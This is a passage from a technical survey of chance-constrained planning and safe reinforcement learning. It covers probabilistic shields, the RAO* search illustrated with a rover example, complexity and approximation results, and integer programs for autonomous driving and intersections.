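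Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by adding a number q, the safety level, to every state. It is the highest probability of failure that the agent may still incur from there, and it starts at the full budget. Whenever the agent picks an action a in state s, it must also assign a safety level to each state that may follow, subject to two conditions:

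Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q(s)

q(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every next state s′

Here β(s′) is the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from s′, or a slight overestimate of it. The first condition stops the agent from allocating more risk than its budget allows, and the second stops it from assigning a level that no policy could meet. Unsafe states have β = 1, so the full probability of immediate failure counts against the budget, and the two conditions reproduce the rule (Δ − r) / (1 − r).

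In the example with three dangers, the agent starts with a budget of q = 0.2. If it faces the first danger, it has at most (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.111 left. Facing the second as well would leave at most 0.012, but the third danger, which is unavoidable, requires 0.1, so the shield blocks the agent from facing the second. If the agent avoids the first danger, it still has 0.2 and may face the second. When no single action fits the budget, the agent can choose randomly between two actions, with probabilities set so that the average risk fits.

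The paper proves that every policy that chooses actions based on the state and safety level keeps the probability of failure within the budget, even if the agent is still learning and acts almost at random. If β is exact, the best policy under the shield is also the best policy for the original problem, so the guarantee does not reduce the achievable reward. This also means that the shield allows stochastic self-destruction, because the agent can assign a level close to 1 to an unlikely next state.

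Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield on six small tasks with risk budgets between 0.1% and 5%. The largest was a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and more than 100,000 states. The shielded agent stayed within the budget throughout training on every task. Two standard methods that learn the constraint from experience also seemed to become safe, but they earned clearly less reward. Where the direct route was too dangerous, the shielded agent learned much more slowly than an unshielded one. The main limitation is that the designer has to know every transition probability that affects safety, although the shield doesn't depend on the rest of the task (in Pac-Man, the coins).

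### What a shield can't know about the agent

The 2025 shield requires the agent to declare its safety levels in advance. Heck and colleagues consider shields that receive only the agent's choices, as the agent makes them. They prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no such shield can both guarantee safety and allow every safe policy.

In their example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability. Each room has a safe action and an action that always fails, and the limit on the probability of failure is 50%. Choosing the failing action in only one room stays within the limit, but choosing it in both makes failure certain. If the agent asks to take the failing action in the first room, whether to allow it depends on what the agent would have done in the second, which it will never visit on this run.

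A shield can deal with this by assuming how safely the agent would have acted elsewhere. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It allows every safe policy, but here it would permit the failing action in both rooms. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks the failing action in both. It is always safe, but in the experiments it blocked about as much as the 2018 design, which allows only actions that don't raise the lowest achievable risk.

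Heck and colleagues also build shields from a record of the agent's past choices. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through the record in order, adding each choice if the worst policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the example, the shield permits the failing action in whichever room comes first in the record and blocks it in the other. An offline version uses an existing record, and an online version adds new choices after every run.

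Online updates can make the shield unsafe if they happen during a run. When the agent arrives in the first room, the shield could change to permit the failing action there, since it still blocks that action in the second room. But if chance had sent the agent to the second room, the shield would have permitted the action there by the same reasoning. Each version of the shield is safe, yet the agent always fails. This is the same kind of error as renewing a budget at each replanning, because the shield decides what to permit in each branch without accounting for what it would have permitted in the others.

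The experiments cover four tasks, three limits and three kinds of agent. These are the results for an agent that ignores safety, on a power-management task and a drone-delivery task:

| Shield | Power management, limit 1%: probability of failure | Actions allowed | Drone, limit 20%: probability of failure | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| 2018 design | 0% | 77.1% | 0% | 20.7% |
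| δ-shield | 47.9% | 100% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Online | 1.0% | 79.0% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Offline | 1.0% | 79.2% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Offline, without memory | 0.9% | 79.4% | 5.4% | 23.9% |

The δ-shield had no effect in either case, but it can do well by luck. On a larger drone task with a limit of 20%, it allowed 91.5% of actions at a failure probability of 13.9%, while the offline shield allowed only 74.3%. The memoryless version, which ignores how the agent reached a state, did slightly better than the others on power management, but on the drone task it blocked most of the actions that the budget could have covered.

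The new shields are fast enough for many uses. The online version handled at least 700 decisions per second, and no shield needed more than 500 MB of extra memory. But they need data, and most took around 40,000 steps to approach their final share of allowed actions. That share is only a rough guide to a shield's value, because a single blocked action may be the one that earns the reward.

### Shields when the state is hidden

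The 2025 safety-level shield and the shields of Heck and colleagues assume that the agent can observe the state. Shields for POMDPs don't, but they generally enforce a failure probability of zero. The shield in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) blocks any action that might take the agent out of the region from which it can certainly avoid failure. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, add shields of this type to a planner based on Monte Carlo tree search, with little effect on its running time. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also requires a failure probability of zero.

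A requirement of zero risk has the practical advantage that the designer only has to know which transitions are possible, not how likely they are. But this requirement is too strict for the rover at the outcrop. Its camera can never completely rule out loose sand, so a shield of this kind would always force the detour.

The closest thing to a POMDP shield with a chosen probability seems to be one sketched on a Jet Propulsion Laboratory poster, *Fast planning under uncertainty with explicit operational and safety guarantees* (2025). The proposed shield computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability of meeting the requirement after each action. It allows the action if the lower bound is above a threshold and blocks it if the upper bound is below it. The poster gives no results for this shield and no rule for updating the threshold. If the threshold stayed fixed during the run, the shield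 would renew the budget at every step.

The safety-level construction could in principle extend to hidden states by assigning a level to each safe belief and replacing next-state probabilities with observation probabilities. But β would be hard to compute, because the shield would need a reliable upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from every belief the agent might reach, and even a problem with two hidden states has infinitely many possible beliefs.

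## How does RAO* find the best policy within the budget?

If an agent has finitely many actions and observations, starts from one known belief, and takes a limited number of steps, it can reach only finitely many beliefs. RAO*, which Santana and colleagues published in 2016, searches these beliefs for the policy that earns the most reward within the risk budget, and is designed to examine as few of them as possible.

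RAO* is short for "Risk-bounded AO*", according to Santana's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic execution of temporal plans with sensing actions and bounded risk* (2016). AO* is an older search method for problems in which the planner picks one action at a time but must prepare for every possible outcome.

### A graph of beliefs

The search begins at the initial belief. Each action there leads to several new beliefs, one for each observation the agent might receive, and the agent can choose among actions again at each new belief. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes the result as a hypergraph, a graph in which a single link can join one belief to several successors.

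The full graph is usually too large to build. With four actions and three observations, each step multiplies the number of possible sequences by 12, so a horizon of ten steps gives about 62 billion. RAO* builds only the part it needs:

1. Start with a graph that contains only the initial belief.
2. Take the best policy in the explored part of the graph, and pick a belief that this policy can reach but for which it has no action yet.
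3. Expand that belief. For every action, add the beliefs that may follow, with their probabilities and immediate risks. Give each new belief an optimistic estimate of the reward still to come and an optimistic estimate of the risk still to come.
4. Work back to the start, updating the reward and the execution risk of every belief on the way. Remove any action whose risk is already more than its branch may carry, then choose the best policy that remains.
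5. Repeat until the best policy has an action for every belief it can reach before the horizon.

A branch is allowed the most risk when the other branches carry as little as possible. To find this limit, the planner subtracts the lowest possible risk of the other branches from the budget and divides the remainder by the branch's probability.

### A search in three expansions

The example of the rover at the outcrop is small enough to work through by hand. As before, the short route earns 10 unless the rover hits sand (probability 0.3), the safe detour earns 4, and using the camera subtracts 1. Suppose the rover can also wait for an orbiter to send a sharper picture, which subtracts 3, but can't use both the camera and the orbiter. The risk budget is 0.10.

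For the optimistic reward, the planner assumes that the rover will be told whether the sand is there before it chooses a route. The rover would then earn 10 if the ground is firm and 4 if it is not, so a belief with sand probability p gets an estimate of 10 − 6p. For the optimistic risk, the planner assumes that nothing goes wrong after any belief it hasn't examined.

The first expansion covers the four actions at the start:

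| Action | Highest possible reward | Lowest possible risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight | 7 | 0.30 | remove |
| Look with the camera | 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 | 0 | best so far |
| Wait for the orbiter | 8.2 − 3 = 5.2 | 0 | keep |
| Take the detour | 4 | 0 | keep |

RAO* immediately rules out driving straight, because the 0.30 probability of being on loose ground at the next step exceeds the risk budget. Of the remaining actions, looking with the camera has the highest estimated value, so RAO* next examines what could happen after the camera reading.

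The second belief RAO* expands is the one after a report of "firm", which has a probability of 0.69. The short route from there has a risk of 0.087 and earns 9.13 on average. This branch may have a risk of up to 0.10 / 0.69 = 0.145, so RAO* keeps the short route. The route's true value of 9.13 replaces the estimate of 9.48, which lowers the value of looking from 7.2 to 6.96. The policy's risk at the start rises from 0 to 0.06.

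The planner's third expansion is of the belief after a report of "loose". The short route has a risk of 0.77 from there, but the branch's risk can be at most 0.10 / 0.31 = 0.32, even if the rover takes no risk after "firm". The planner therefore removes the short route and chooses the detour. The detour earns 4, less than the 5.35 estimated for this branch, so the value of looking falls to 6.54.

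The policy is now complete, and its value is exact. Waiting can't earn more than 5.2 or the detour more than 4, so the search ends. The planner never had to evaluate the beliefs that could result from the orbiter's picture, which could number in the thousands in a realistic model.

With a budget of 0.05, the "firm" branch may carry a risk of at most 0.05 / 0.69 = 0.072 after the second expansion, less than the 0.087 that the short route needs. The planner must therefore choose the detour there, which lowers the highest possible reward for looking to 3.42. Waiting is now the most promising action, at 5.2, so the planner expands it next. If the picture would settle the question completely, the rover waits, earns 5.2 on average and runs no risk.

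### Why can't the planner settle each branch separately?

In ordinary dynamic programming, the best plan after one observation doesn't depend on the plan after another. A shared risk budget links them. Suppose two observations are equally likely, the budget is 0.10, and the agent can be careful or bold after each:

| Observation | Careful: reward | Careful: risk | Bold: reward | Bold: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
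| Left | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Right | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 |

Either branch may carry a risk of 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.2 if the other carries none, so pruning removes neither bold action. Taking both would give a risk of 0.2 at the start, twice the budget, so the agent can be bold in only one branch. It should choose the left, for an average reward of 7. If the planner settled the right branch first and gave it the whole budget, the average reward would be 6.

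Zhitnikov and Indelman note that RAO* prunes by a necessary condition. The test removes only actions that can't belong to any allowed policy, so an action that passes may still break the constraint. After pruning, the planner still has to compare combinations of actions across branches to find the best policy, and two choices in each of ten branches give 1,024 combinations.

This is why the running time of RAO* varies so much. *Vulcan* (2018), which proposes a sampling-based rival, says that RAO* quickly solves very large problems when its estimates are good. In the worst case, RAO* has to recompute the best policy each time it adds to the graph and may go through every possible policy.

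### What exactly does RAO* guarantee?

If the search runs to the end, RAO* returns a deterministic policy for a finite horizon whose execution risk at the start is at most Δ. No other deterministic policy within the budget has a higher expected reward. If no policy meets the budget, the search eventually removes every action at the start and reports that there is no solution.

The result requires discrete sets of states, actions and observations, so a designer whose sensor measures distance in metres first has to sort the readings into a limited number of intervals. It also requires a correct model. If the rover's camera misses the sand 40% of the time instead of 20%, looking first has a true risk of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, but RAO* would still calculate it as 0.06.

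The restriction to deterministic policies also matters, because choosing between two policies by coin toss can earn more reward within the same budget. In their 2018 paper *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives*, Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues note that the loss from not randomising has no upper limit, since it can grow with the reward of the riskier policy. They add that Santana and colleagues had already recognised that randomised policies are more powerful.

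The proof that RAO* finds the best policy within the budget assumes that the planner never underestimates reward or overestimates risk. If the planner had given looking a value of 5 instead of 7.2, it would have expanded waiting first, found a complete policy worth 5.2 and stopped. If it had estimated a risk of 0.2 after a report of "firm", above the 0.145 allowed on that branch, it would have discarded the best policy without examining it.

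Neither mistake would have made the final policy unsafe. By the time a policy is complete, the planner has replaced every estimate in it with a calculated value, so the risk it calculates for the policy is the true risk under the model. As long as the search finishes, bad estimates lead to a lower reward or a longer search.

### Where do good estimates come from?

An estimated risk of zero is always valid, but the planner then discovers dangers only when its search reaches them. Suppose every route to a rover's target ends at a gully where the rover fails with probability 8%, and the budget is 10%. An early shortcut with a risk of 3% would bring the total to 1 − 0.97 × 0.92 ≈ 10.8%. The planner removes the shortcut immediately if it starts with an estimate of 8%, but with an estimate of zero it keeps the shortcut until its search reaches the gully. If five steps lie in between, with four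 actions and three observations each, it could have to explore 248,832 sequences of actions and observations first.

MIT CSAIL's *Risk, reward and robots*, a news article about the algorithm, gives an example of such a quick estimate. A planner that has to get a car somewhere on time can check whether driving in a straight line at the maximum allowed speed would take too long. If so, every real route is too slow, and the planner can discard the whole branch without studying any of them. The article also describes related work by Santana and others on replacing curved probability distributions with straight-line approximations, which never overestimate the risk and which a computer can evaluate thousands of times faster than the curves.

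Such shortcuts depend on knowing the domain. *Vulcan* argues that strong estimates are hard to develop in an unfamiliar environment, and that a designer will find it easier to say which action usually looks best than to estimate future reward or risk numerically. That seems fair for a robot in an unmapped building, but less so for a power network or a road map, where a simplified version of the problem often gives a bound.

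### Restoring power and collecting data

Santana and colleagues demonstrated RAO* in two domains, power supply restoration and autonomous science agents.

In power supply restoration, a fault has cut off part of a distribution network. *The Power Supply Restoration Benchmark* (Thiébaux, 2007) describes the task as locating the faulty lines and reconfiguring the network to isolate them. A joint risk budget makes sense here because a switch that reconnects customers may also reconnect the fault. Waiting until the fault's location is certain would leave customers without power for longer.

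This task fits the assumptions of RAO* well, since a switch is either open or closed and a line is either faulty or sound. There can still be many possible hidden states. If each of 20 lines may be faulty, there are about a million combinations, but only 211 if at most two lines can be faulty at once.

MIT CSAIL gives the example of an underwater robot, worth millions of dollars, that has to gather scientific data without supervision. Its operators might accept a 90% probability that it takes all its readings, but want a 99.9% probability that it doesn't hit a rock face at high speed. The user sets these thresholds before the search begins, and the planner drops any branch that doesn't meet them. The finished plan includes contingencies and the sensor readings or delays that should trigger each one.

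Santana's thesis incorporates RAO* into CLARK, a larger system that plans activities whose durations are uncertain. A second algorithm, PARIS, handles the scheduling in polynomial time, so its running time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Using a separate algorithm for scheduling makes sense because a search over discrete beliefs is poorly suited to tracking exactly when each activity ends.

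### Stopping the search early

Many planners are "anytime" algorithms, which return the best answer found so far if the user interrupts them. Interrupting RAO* is dangerous because the optimistic risk estimates it needs to guarantee an optimal policy understate the risk of an unfinished one.

Chatterjee and colleagues came across the problem while studying a different constraint, a limit on the probability that an agent's total payoff falls below a threshold. They show that a designer can turn a problem with this constraint into a chance-constrained POMDP by adding the time and the payoff so far to the state, and marking final states with too little payoff as unsafe. RAO* could then solve it in principle, but they give this example of what may happen if RAO* runs out of time.

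The agent starts in state s and moves to t or u with equal probability. In t it has two actions. Action a leads to a safe state with a payoff of 10. Action b leads with equal probability to a safe state with a payoff of 10,000 or to an unsafe state. From u, every action leads to an unsafe state. The budget is 2/3.

Suppose the search has explored everything except what follows u when the user stops it. The planner estimates the risk from u as zero, so its figures are:

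| Action in t | Risk the partial search reports | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4 |

Action b has the much higher payoff and appears to use less than half of the budget, so the planner chooses it. Its true risk is 3/4, over the limit. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that RAO* visits beliefs in an order set by a heuristic, so it isn't guaranteed to have examined u earlier.

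If the search had finished, RAO* would have rejected b and chosen a. Taking the first step and then planning from t does not replace finishing the search, because whether the agent may choose b depends on the risk in u, which the agent can no longer reach on this run.

To stop early safely, the planner needs a second figure for each belief, an upper bound on the lowest risk the agent can achieve from there. For a belief the planner hasn't examined, this bound starts at 1, as if failure were certain. The planner may stop at any time, provided it chooses a policy whose upper bound fits the budget. In the example, the upper bound is 3/4 for b and 1/2 for a, so the planner would choose a without examining u.

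A bound of 1 is often so pessimistic that no unfinished policy meets the budget. Chatterjee and colleagues say that the planner has to find enough successful paths to lower the bound, and their sampling-based planner, RAMCP, does this. A known fallback can lower it much faster. The rover can always take the detour from where it stands, so the lowest achievable risk is zero after either camera report. If its operators stopped the search after the second expansion, the rover could look, then take the short route after "firm" and the detour after "loose", which the planner hasn't examined. This policy has a risk of 0.06 and a reward of 6.54. It happens to be the best policy, but at that stage the search would have shown only that no policy can earn more than 6.96.

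The pruning in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* also keeps dangerous actions out of an early answer, but it doesn't apply directly to RAO* because it enforces a different constraint from the joint bound.

### From rovers to traffic

A rover's operators may have all night to plan, but a car in traffic needs an answer almost at once. It also moves continuously, among other vehicles that the planner doesn't control. Huang, Jasour and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Risk-Aware Conditional Planning with Applications in Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted RAO* to this setting in work they presented in 2018. They call their version iterative RAO*, or iRAO*. (Deyo (2018), in *Online risk-aware conditional planning with qualitative autonomous driving applications*, expands the same name as "Incremental Risk-aware AO*".)

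The model has one vehicle that the planner controls and several that it doesn't. Each picks from a set of manoeuvres, such as staying in its lane or changing lanes. Before the drive, the system computes a library of manoeuvres for its own vehicle, including the uncertainty in each, and prepares an initial policy. During the drive, the planner looks up sequences of manoeuvres in the library and searches for a conditional plan that meets the risk bound over a short horizon. It replans as the traffic changes. Huang, Jasour and colleagues demonstrated the method on two driving problems.

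The library reduces continuous motion to a handful of choices, but other vehicles still make the graph grow quickly. Suppose the planner's car has five manoeuvres and each of two other cars has three. One step then has 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 combinations, and three steps have 91,125. Adding a third other car raises the three-step total to about 2.5 million. Planning far ahead in heavy traffic is therefore infeasible without very effective pruning.

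iRAO* is faster than RAO* but guarantees less. Its plan can be optimal only among the manoeuvres in the library. If the library contains lane changes that take three and five seconds, the planner won't find the four-second one that would have fitted a gap. The plan also covers only a short horizon, so it may take the car into a lane that turns out to be a poor choice a minute later. Limiting the risk of each short plan doesn't limit the risk of the whole journey unless the planner also tracks how much of the budget it has already used.

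Manoeuvres that take different amounts of time cause another difficulty. *Risk-Aware Reasoning for Autonomous Vehicles* points out that standard CC-POMDPs allow only sequential actions without durations. If one car takes four seconds to change lanes and another brakes for two, there may be no moment when both start a new action. Deyo adds variable durations to the driving model and develops two ways to handle the extra complexity.

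The risk of a manoeuvre also depends on what the other drivers intend to do. In *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019) combine a POMDP solver with an algorithm that recognises these intentions. They argue that a planner without such an algorithm will be either reckless or too careful. Suppose that merging in front of another car leads to a collision with probability 4% if its driver keeps going, and never if the driver yields. A planner that considers both equally likely puts the risk at 2% and, under a budget of 1%, stays in its lane. If the other car slows down and the recogniser becomes 95% sure that the driver is yielding, the estimate falls to 0.2% and the planner merges. But if drivers yield in only 70% of such cases, the true risk is 1.2%, and the recogniser's error has put the plan over budget even though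 the search was correct.

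## How hard is the problem, and what can linear and integer programs solve?

A planner that can't observe the state directly has to work through a tree of beliefs that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 5 actions and 4 observations, each belief leads to 20 others, so there are 400 beliefs after two steps, 3.2 million after five and about 10 trillion after ten.

Without a risk budget, dynamic programming solves for each belief only once. A shared budget makes the choices in different branches depend on each other, so in the worst case the planner has to compare whole policies. With five actions and four possible observations per step, a five-step policy specifies an action for each of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 situations, so there are 5³⁴¹ deterministic policies, a number with 239 digits.

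### What do the complexity results rule out?

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a finite-horizon POMDP is PSPACE-complete if the horizon may grow with the rest of the problem. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, which is memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and unlimited time. *Optimal Control of Infinite Horizon Partially Observable Decision Processes* (2009) notes that PSPACE is a broader class than NP, which suggests that POMDPs are harder than NP-complete problems.

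Accepting a worse policy doesn't make the problem easy in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena et al., 2001) proves that for stationary policies, which use the same rule at every step, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed share of the best reward, not even 1%, unless P = NP, which few researchers believe. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that the problem is undecidable over an unlimited horizon, so no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time.

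These results concern the worst case. A search such as RAO* may still solve a particular problem quickly, but no planner will be fast on every problem, and a designer who wants a guaranteed answer needs a finite horizon.

A short, fixed horizon makes an ordinary POMDP tractable. If the plan always has three steps, doubling both the number of actions and the number of observations multiplies the last layer of the tree by 4³ = 64. This growth is polynomial, so the planner can work back through the whole tree. Khonji and colleagues proved in 2019 that once the problem has a constraint, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even at a constant horizon.

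### Choosing risks under a limit

The difficulty resembles that of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. Suppose a rover lands at one of three sites, learns which one it is, and then either drills or leaves. The table shows what drilling at each site adds to the whole plan's reward and risk, weighted by the probability of landing there.

| Site | Added reward | Added risk |
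|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.06 |
| B | 5 | 0.05 |
| C | 5 | 0.05 |

With a risk budget of 0.10, the best deterministic plan is to drill at B and C but not at A, for a reward of 10. A planner that chose sites in order of reward per unit of risk would pick A first and not have enough budget left for either B or C. With 50 possible sites there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, although the rover makes only one decision on each run. Any knapsack problem can be written in this form, with one observation for each item, so a fast exact planner would also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

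### The 2019 approximation scheme

Like knapsack problems, chance-constrained POMDPs with a constant horizon are NP-hard but easy to approximate. Khonji and colleagues gave a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for these POMDPs. The user chooses an error ε, and the scheme returns a deterministic policy that meets the risk budget and earns at least 1 − ε times the best possible reward. Its running time is polynomial in both the problem size and 1/ε.

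The standard scheme for the knapsack problem shows how this is possible. It lists every total reward and records the lowest risk that achieves it. For the three sites, the list is:

| Total reward | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 12 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The answer is the highest reward on the list with a risk of at most 0.10. If the rewards were long decimals, the list could need an entry for every combination, so the scheme rounds the rewards down to multiples of a small unit. For 50 sites and an error of 1%, the list needs at most 250,000 entries, which take about 12.5 million steps to fill in. Halving the error doubles the number of steps. The scheme doesn't round the risks, so the result never exceeds the risk budget.

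A long horizon is a much bigger obstacle than high accuracy. A method that works on the belief tree has to process every belief, and with 5 actions and 4 observations, each extra step multiplies the number of beliefs by 20. At ten steps, it would have to process trillions of beliefs even if a very large error were allowed. The running time is polynomial only because the definition holds the horizon constant. *Approximability and efficient algorithms for constrained fixed-horizon POMDPs with durative actions* (Khonji, 2023) extends the model to actions of different durations.

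### Longer horizons when the state is visible

If the agent can see the state, the planner can merge all histories that reach the same state at the same step, so the number of cases no longer grows exponentially with the horizon. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives an approximation scheme for this setting that finds deterministic policies under a limit on expected cost, at any horizon. A joint risk budget can be written as such a limit if the state includes the failure flag, so that each failed run incurs a cost of 1 only once.

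The 2024 paper also says that chance constraints are impossible to approximate. This doesn't contradict the above, because the paper uses the term to mean a limit on the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some amount. To enforce such a limit, the planner has to track the total so far, which can take a huge number of values, whereas the failure flag takes only two.

*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) covers this harder kind of constraint by letting the policy exceed its limits slightly. For a joint risk budget Δ, the policy earns at least as much as the best deterministic policy that stays within Δ, but its risk may be as high as Δ + ε. As in the 2025 safety-level shield, the agent assigns a budget to each possible next state. The risk can exceed Δ because the algorithm rounds these budgets up to limit how many different values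 it must consider.

A designer who can't accept any excess could run the algorithm with a budget of Δ − ε. The guarantee on reward would then apply only to that smaller budget, and even a tiny cut in the budget can greatly reduce the reward, as it did for the rover at the outcrop.

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. For one constraint with costs between 0 and 1, McMahan's bound on the running time is proportional to h⁷S⁶A/ε³, where h is the horizon, S the number of states, A the number of actions and ε the error. With 10 steps, 100 states, 5 actions and an error of 0.01, this expression equals 5 × 10²⁵. Real runs may need far fewer operations, but the bound doesn't guarantee that they will finish in a practical amount of time.

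### Writing a two-step problem as a program

A more practical option is to use a general-purpose solver. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables under limits on other weighted sums of those variables. An integer linear program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Alyassi and Khonji, in work first presented in 2021, write the version of the problem where the agent can see its state as an integer linear program. Each main variable is the probability that the agent is in a given state at a given step and takes a given action.

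Suppose a rover makes two decisions. It first takes either a shortcut or the road to a ridge, and then either crosses the ridge or goes round it. The shortcut and the crossing each have a 0.1 probability of failure, which ends the run. Choosing the shortcut earns 2, crossing earns 8 and going round earns 4. Let u and v be the probabilities of taking the shortcut and the road, and let c and g be the probabilities of reaching the ridge and then crossing it or going round. The program is:

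maximise 2u + 8c + 4g

subject to:

u + v = 1

c + g = 0.9u + v

0.1u + 0.1c ≤ Δ

u, v, c, g ≥ 0

The two equations are flow constraints. The first ensures that the rover always makes an initial choice. The second sets the probability of leaving the ridge equal to the probability of reaching it, which is 0.9 by the shortcut and 1 by the road. The line with Δ limits the execution risk. It can be a simple sum because c already includes the probability of surviving the first step. If the rover takes the shortcut and then crosses, u = 1 and c = 0.9, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19.

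To get a deterministic policy, the program needs a variable z for each action that can only be 0 or 1:

z_u + z_v ≤ 1 and z_c + z_g ≤ 1

u ≤ z_u, v ≤ z_v, c ≤ z_c, g ≤ z_g

At most one z in each state can be 1, and an action whose z is 0 has probability 0. This leaves four policies:

| First choice | At the ridge | Reward | Execution risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Go round | 4 | 0 |
| Shortcut | Go round | 5.6 | 0.10 |
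| Road | Cross | 8 | 0.10 |
| Shortcut | Cross | 9.2 | 0.19 |

With Δ = 0.10, the solver takes the road and crosses the ridge.

The general program has to allow for runs that continue after a failure and still earn reward, so Alyassi and Khonji use two sets of flow variables. The first set covers every run and determines the reward. The second covers only the runs that are still safe and determines the risk. It does this by multiplying the flow out of each state by the probability of not failing there. The z variables make both sets use the same action in each state.

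### Why drop the whole numbers?

If Δ falls to 0.05, the only policy the integer program allows is to take the road and go round, for a reward of 4. Dropping the z variables leaves a linear program, whose solution is v = 1 and c = g = 0.5. The rover then chooses between the two actions at the ridge with equal probability, for a reward of 6 at a risk of exactly 0.05. The fractions in the solution are probabilities of choosing an action, so the policy is randomised and can achieve a higher reward.

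The linear program is also much easier to solve. For the three drilling sites, we can solve it by taking risks in order of reward per unit of risk, which means drilling at A every time and at B with probability 0.8, for a reward of 11. Solvers can find the optimum of any linear program in polynomial time. An integer solver typically has to fix some z at 0, then at 1, and solve a linear program for each case. The number of cases can double with every variable it has to fix.

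However, when the program has separate flow variables for reward and risk, the relaxation gives only an upper limit on what a real policy can earn. Suppose the agent reaches some state in half of all runs and can either cross or go round there. If z may be fractional, both actions can have z = 0.5. The reward variables can then describe a policy that always crosses, while the risk variables describe one that always goes round. The program therefore counts the reward of crossing but the risk of going round. Adding the failure flag to the state fixes this, because a single set of variables can then give both reward and risk.

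Alyassi and Khonji round the relaxed program's solution by picking one action in each state at random, with probabilities proportional to z. If the resulting policy exceeds the budget, they draw again. The final policy is deterministic and within the budget, but there is no guarantee on its reward.

### Highway driving

Alyassi and Khonji tested both methods on two problems. In one, a car shares a three-lane highway with six human-driven cars and at each step can keep its speed, speed up, slow down or change lanes in either direction. The other is a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 cells, 5% of them risky, in which a robot's moves succeed 80% of the time. Both problems minimise cost. With a risk budget of 5%, the results were:

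| Problem | Steps | States in the graph, counted per step | Integer program: time | Integer program: cost | Rounding: time | Rounding: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 4 | 2,438 | 0.17 s | 6.26 | 0.10 s | 6.45 |
| Highway | 7 | 49,526 | 20.6 s | 9.32 | 3.9 s | 9.76 |
| Grid | 10 | 506 | 0.29 s | 13.60 | 0.06 s | 13.83 |
| Grid | 35 | 16,206 | 126 s | 42.56 | 29 s | 43.69 |

Merging histories saves a lot of work. At six steps, the highway problem has 20,576 nodes as a graph but 31.8 million as a tree. The size of the grid overstates how large the robot problem is, because a robot that starts in the middle and makes 35 moves can't leave a square of 71 by 71 cells. A grid of that size would have produced the same number of nodes.

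The number of variables in the paper's formulation grows polynomially with the horizon, but the solving time may not, so the paper's claim of polynomial scaling may apply only to the formulation's size. When the horizon increased from four to seven steps, the highway graph grew about 20-fold and the solving time about 125-fold. A solving time of twenty seconds is also far too long for a car that has to react to traffic.

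In these four cases, rounding took between a fifth and three-fifths as long as the integer program, and its solutions cost 2% to 5% more. Rounding also benefited less from a larger budget. On the grid with 35 steps, raising the budget to 10% lowered the integer program's cost to 40.39 but left the rounded solution's cost at 43.69. The optimal cost was then 92% of the rounded one, although the paper gives 94% as the lowest such ratio for the grid.

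### An intersection with several vehicles

When vehicles plan together, the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. *Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection* (Khonji, Alyassi and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this growth by coordinating vehicles only where their paths cross. With two actions each, 16 vehicles have 65,536 joint actions, but a crossing point between two of them has only four. The program stays polynomial in size as long as few vehicles meet at any one point. Further constraints make each vehicle take the same action at all of its crossing points.

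The program adds the risks at the different points. The paper treats this sum as exact if any two vehicles can collide at only one point. But different pairs can still collide on the same run, so in general the sum is a union bound and may overstate the risk.

For 16 autonomous vehicles and a risk budget of 5%, the solver took these times:

| Steps planned ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
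| Two actions per vehicle | 0.01 s | 0.06 s | 0.23 s | 0.66 s | 2.17 s | 6.66 s |
| Three actions per vehicle | 0.04 s | 1.09 s | – | – | – | – |

The controller replans every second, which gives it enough time to look four steps ahead with two actions. The paper also describes looking two steps ahead with three actions as feasible, though this takes slightly more than a second.

A driving simulation compared the program with a first-come-first-served controller that applied the same limit to each vehicle's action separately. The table gives the number of vehicles that crossed per minute, with two actions per vehicle:

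| Risk budget | First come, first served | Program, one step ahead | Program, three steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 82 | 110 | 95 |
| 1% | 82 | 156 | 146 |
| 5% | 83 | 161 | 155 |
| 15% | 83 | 162 | 158 |

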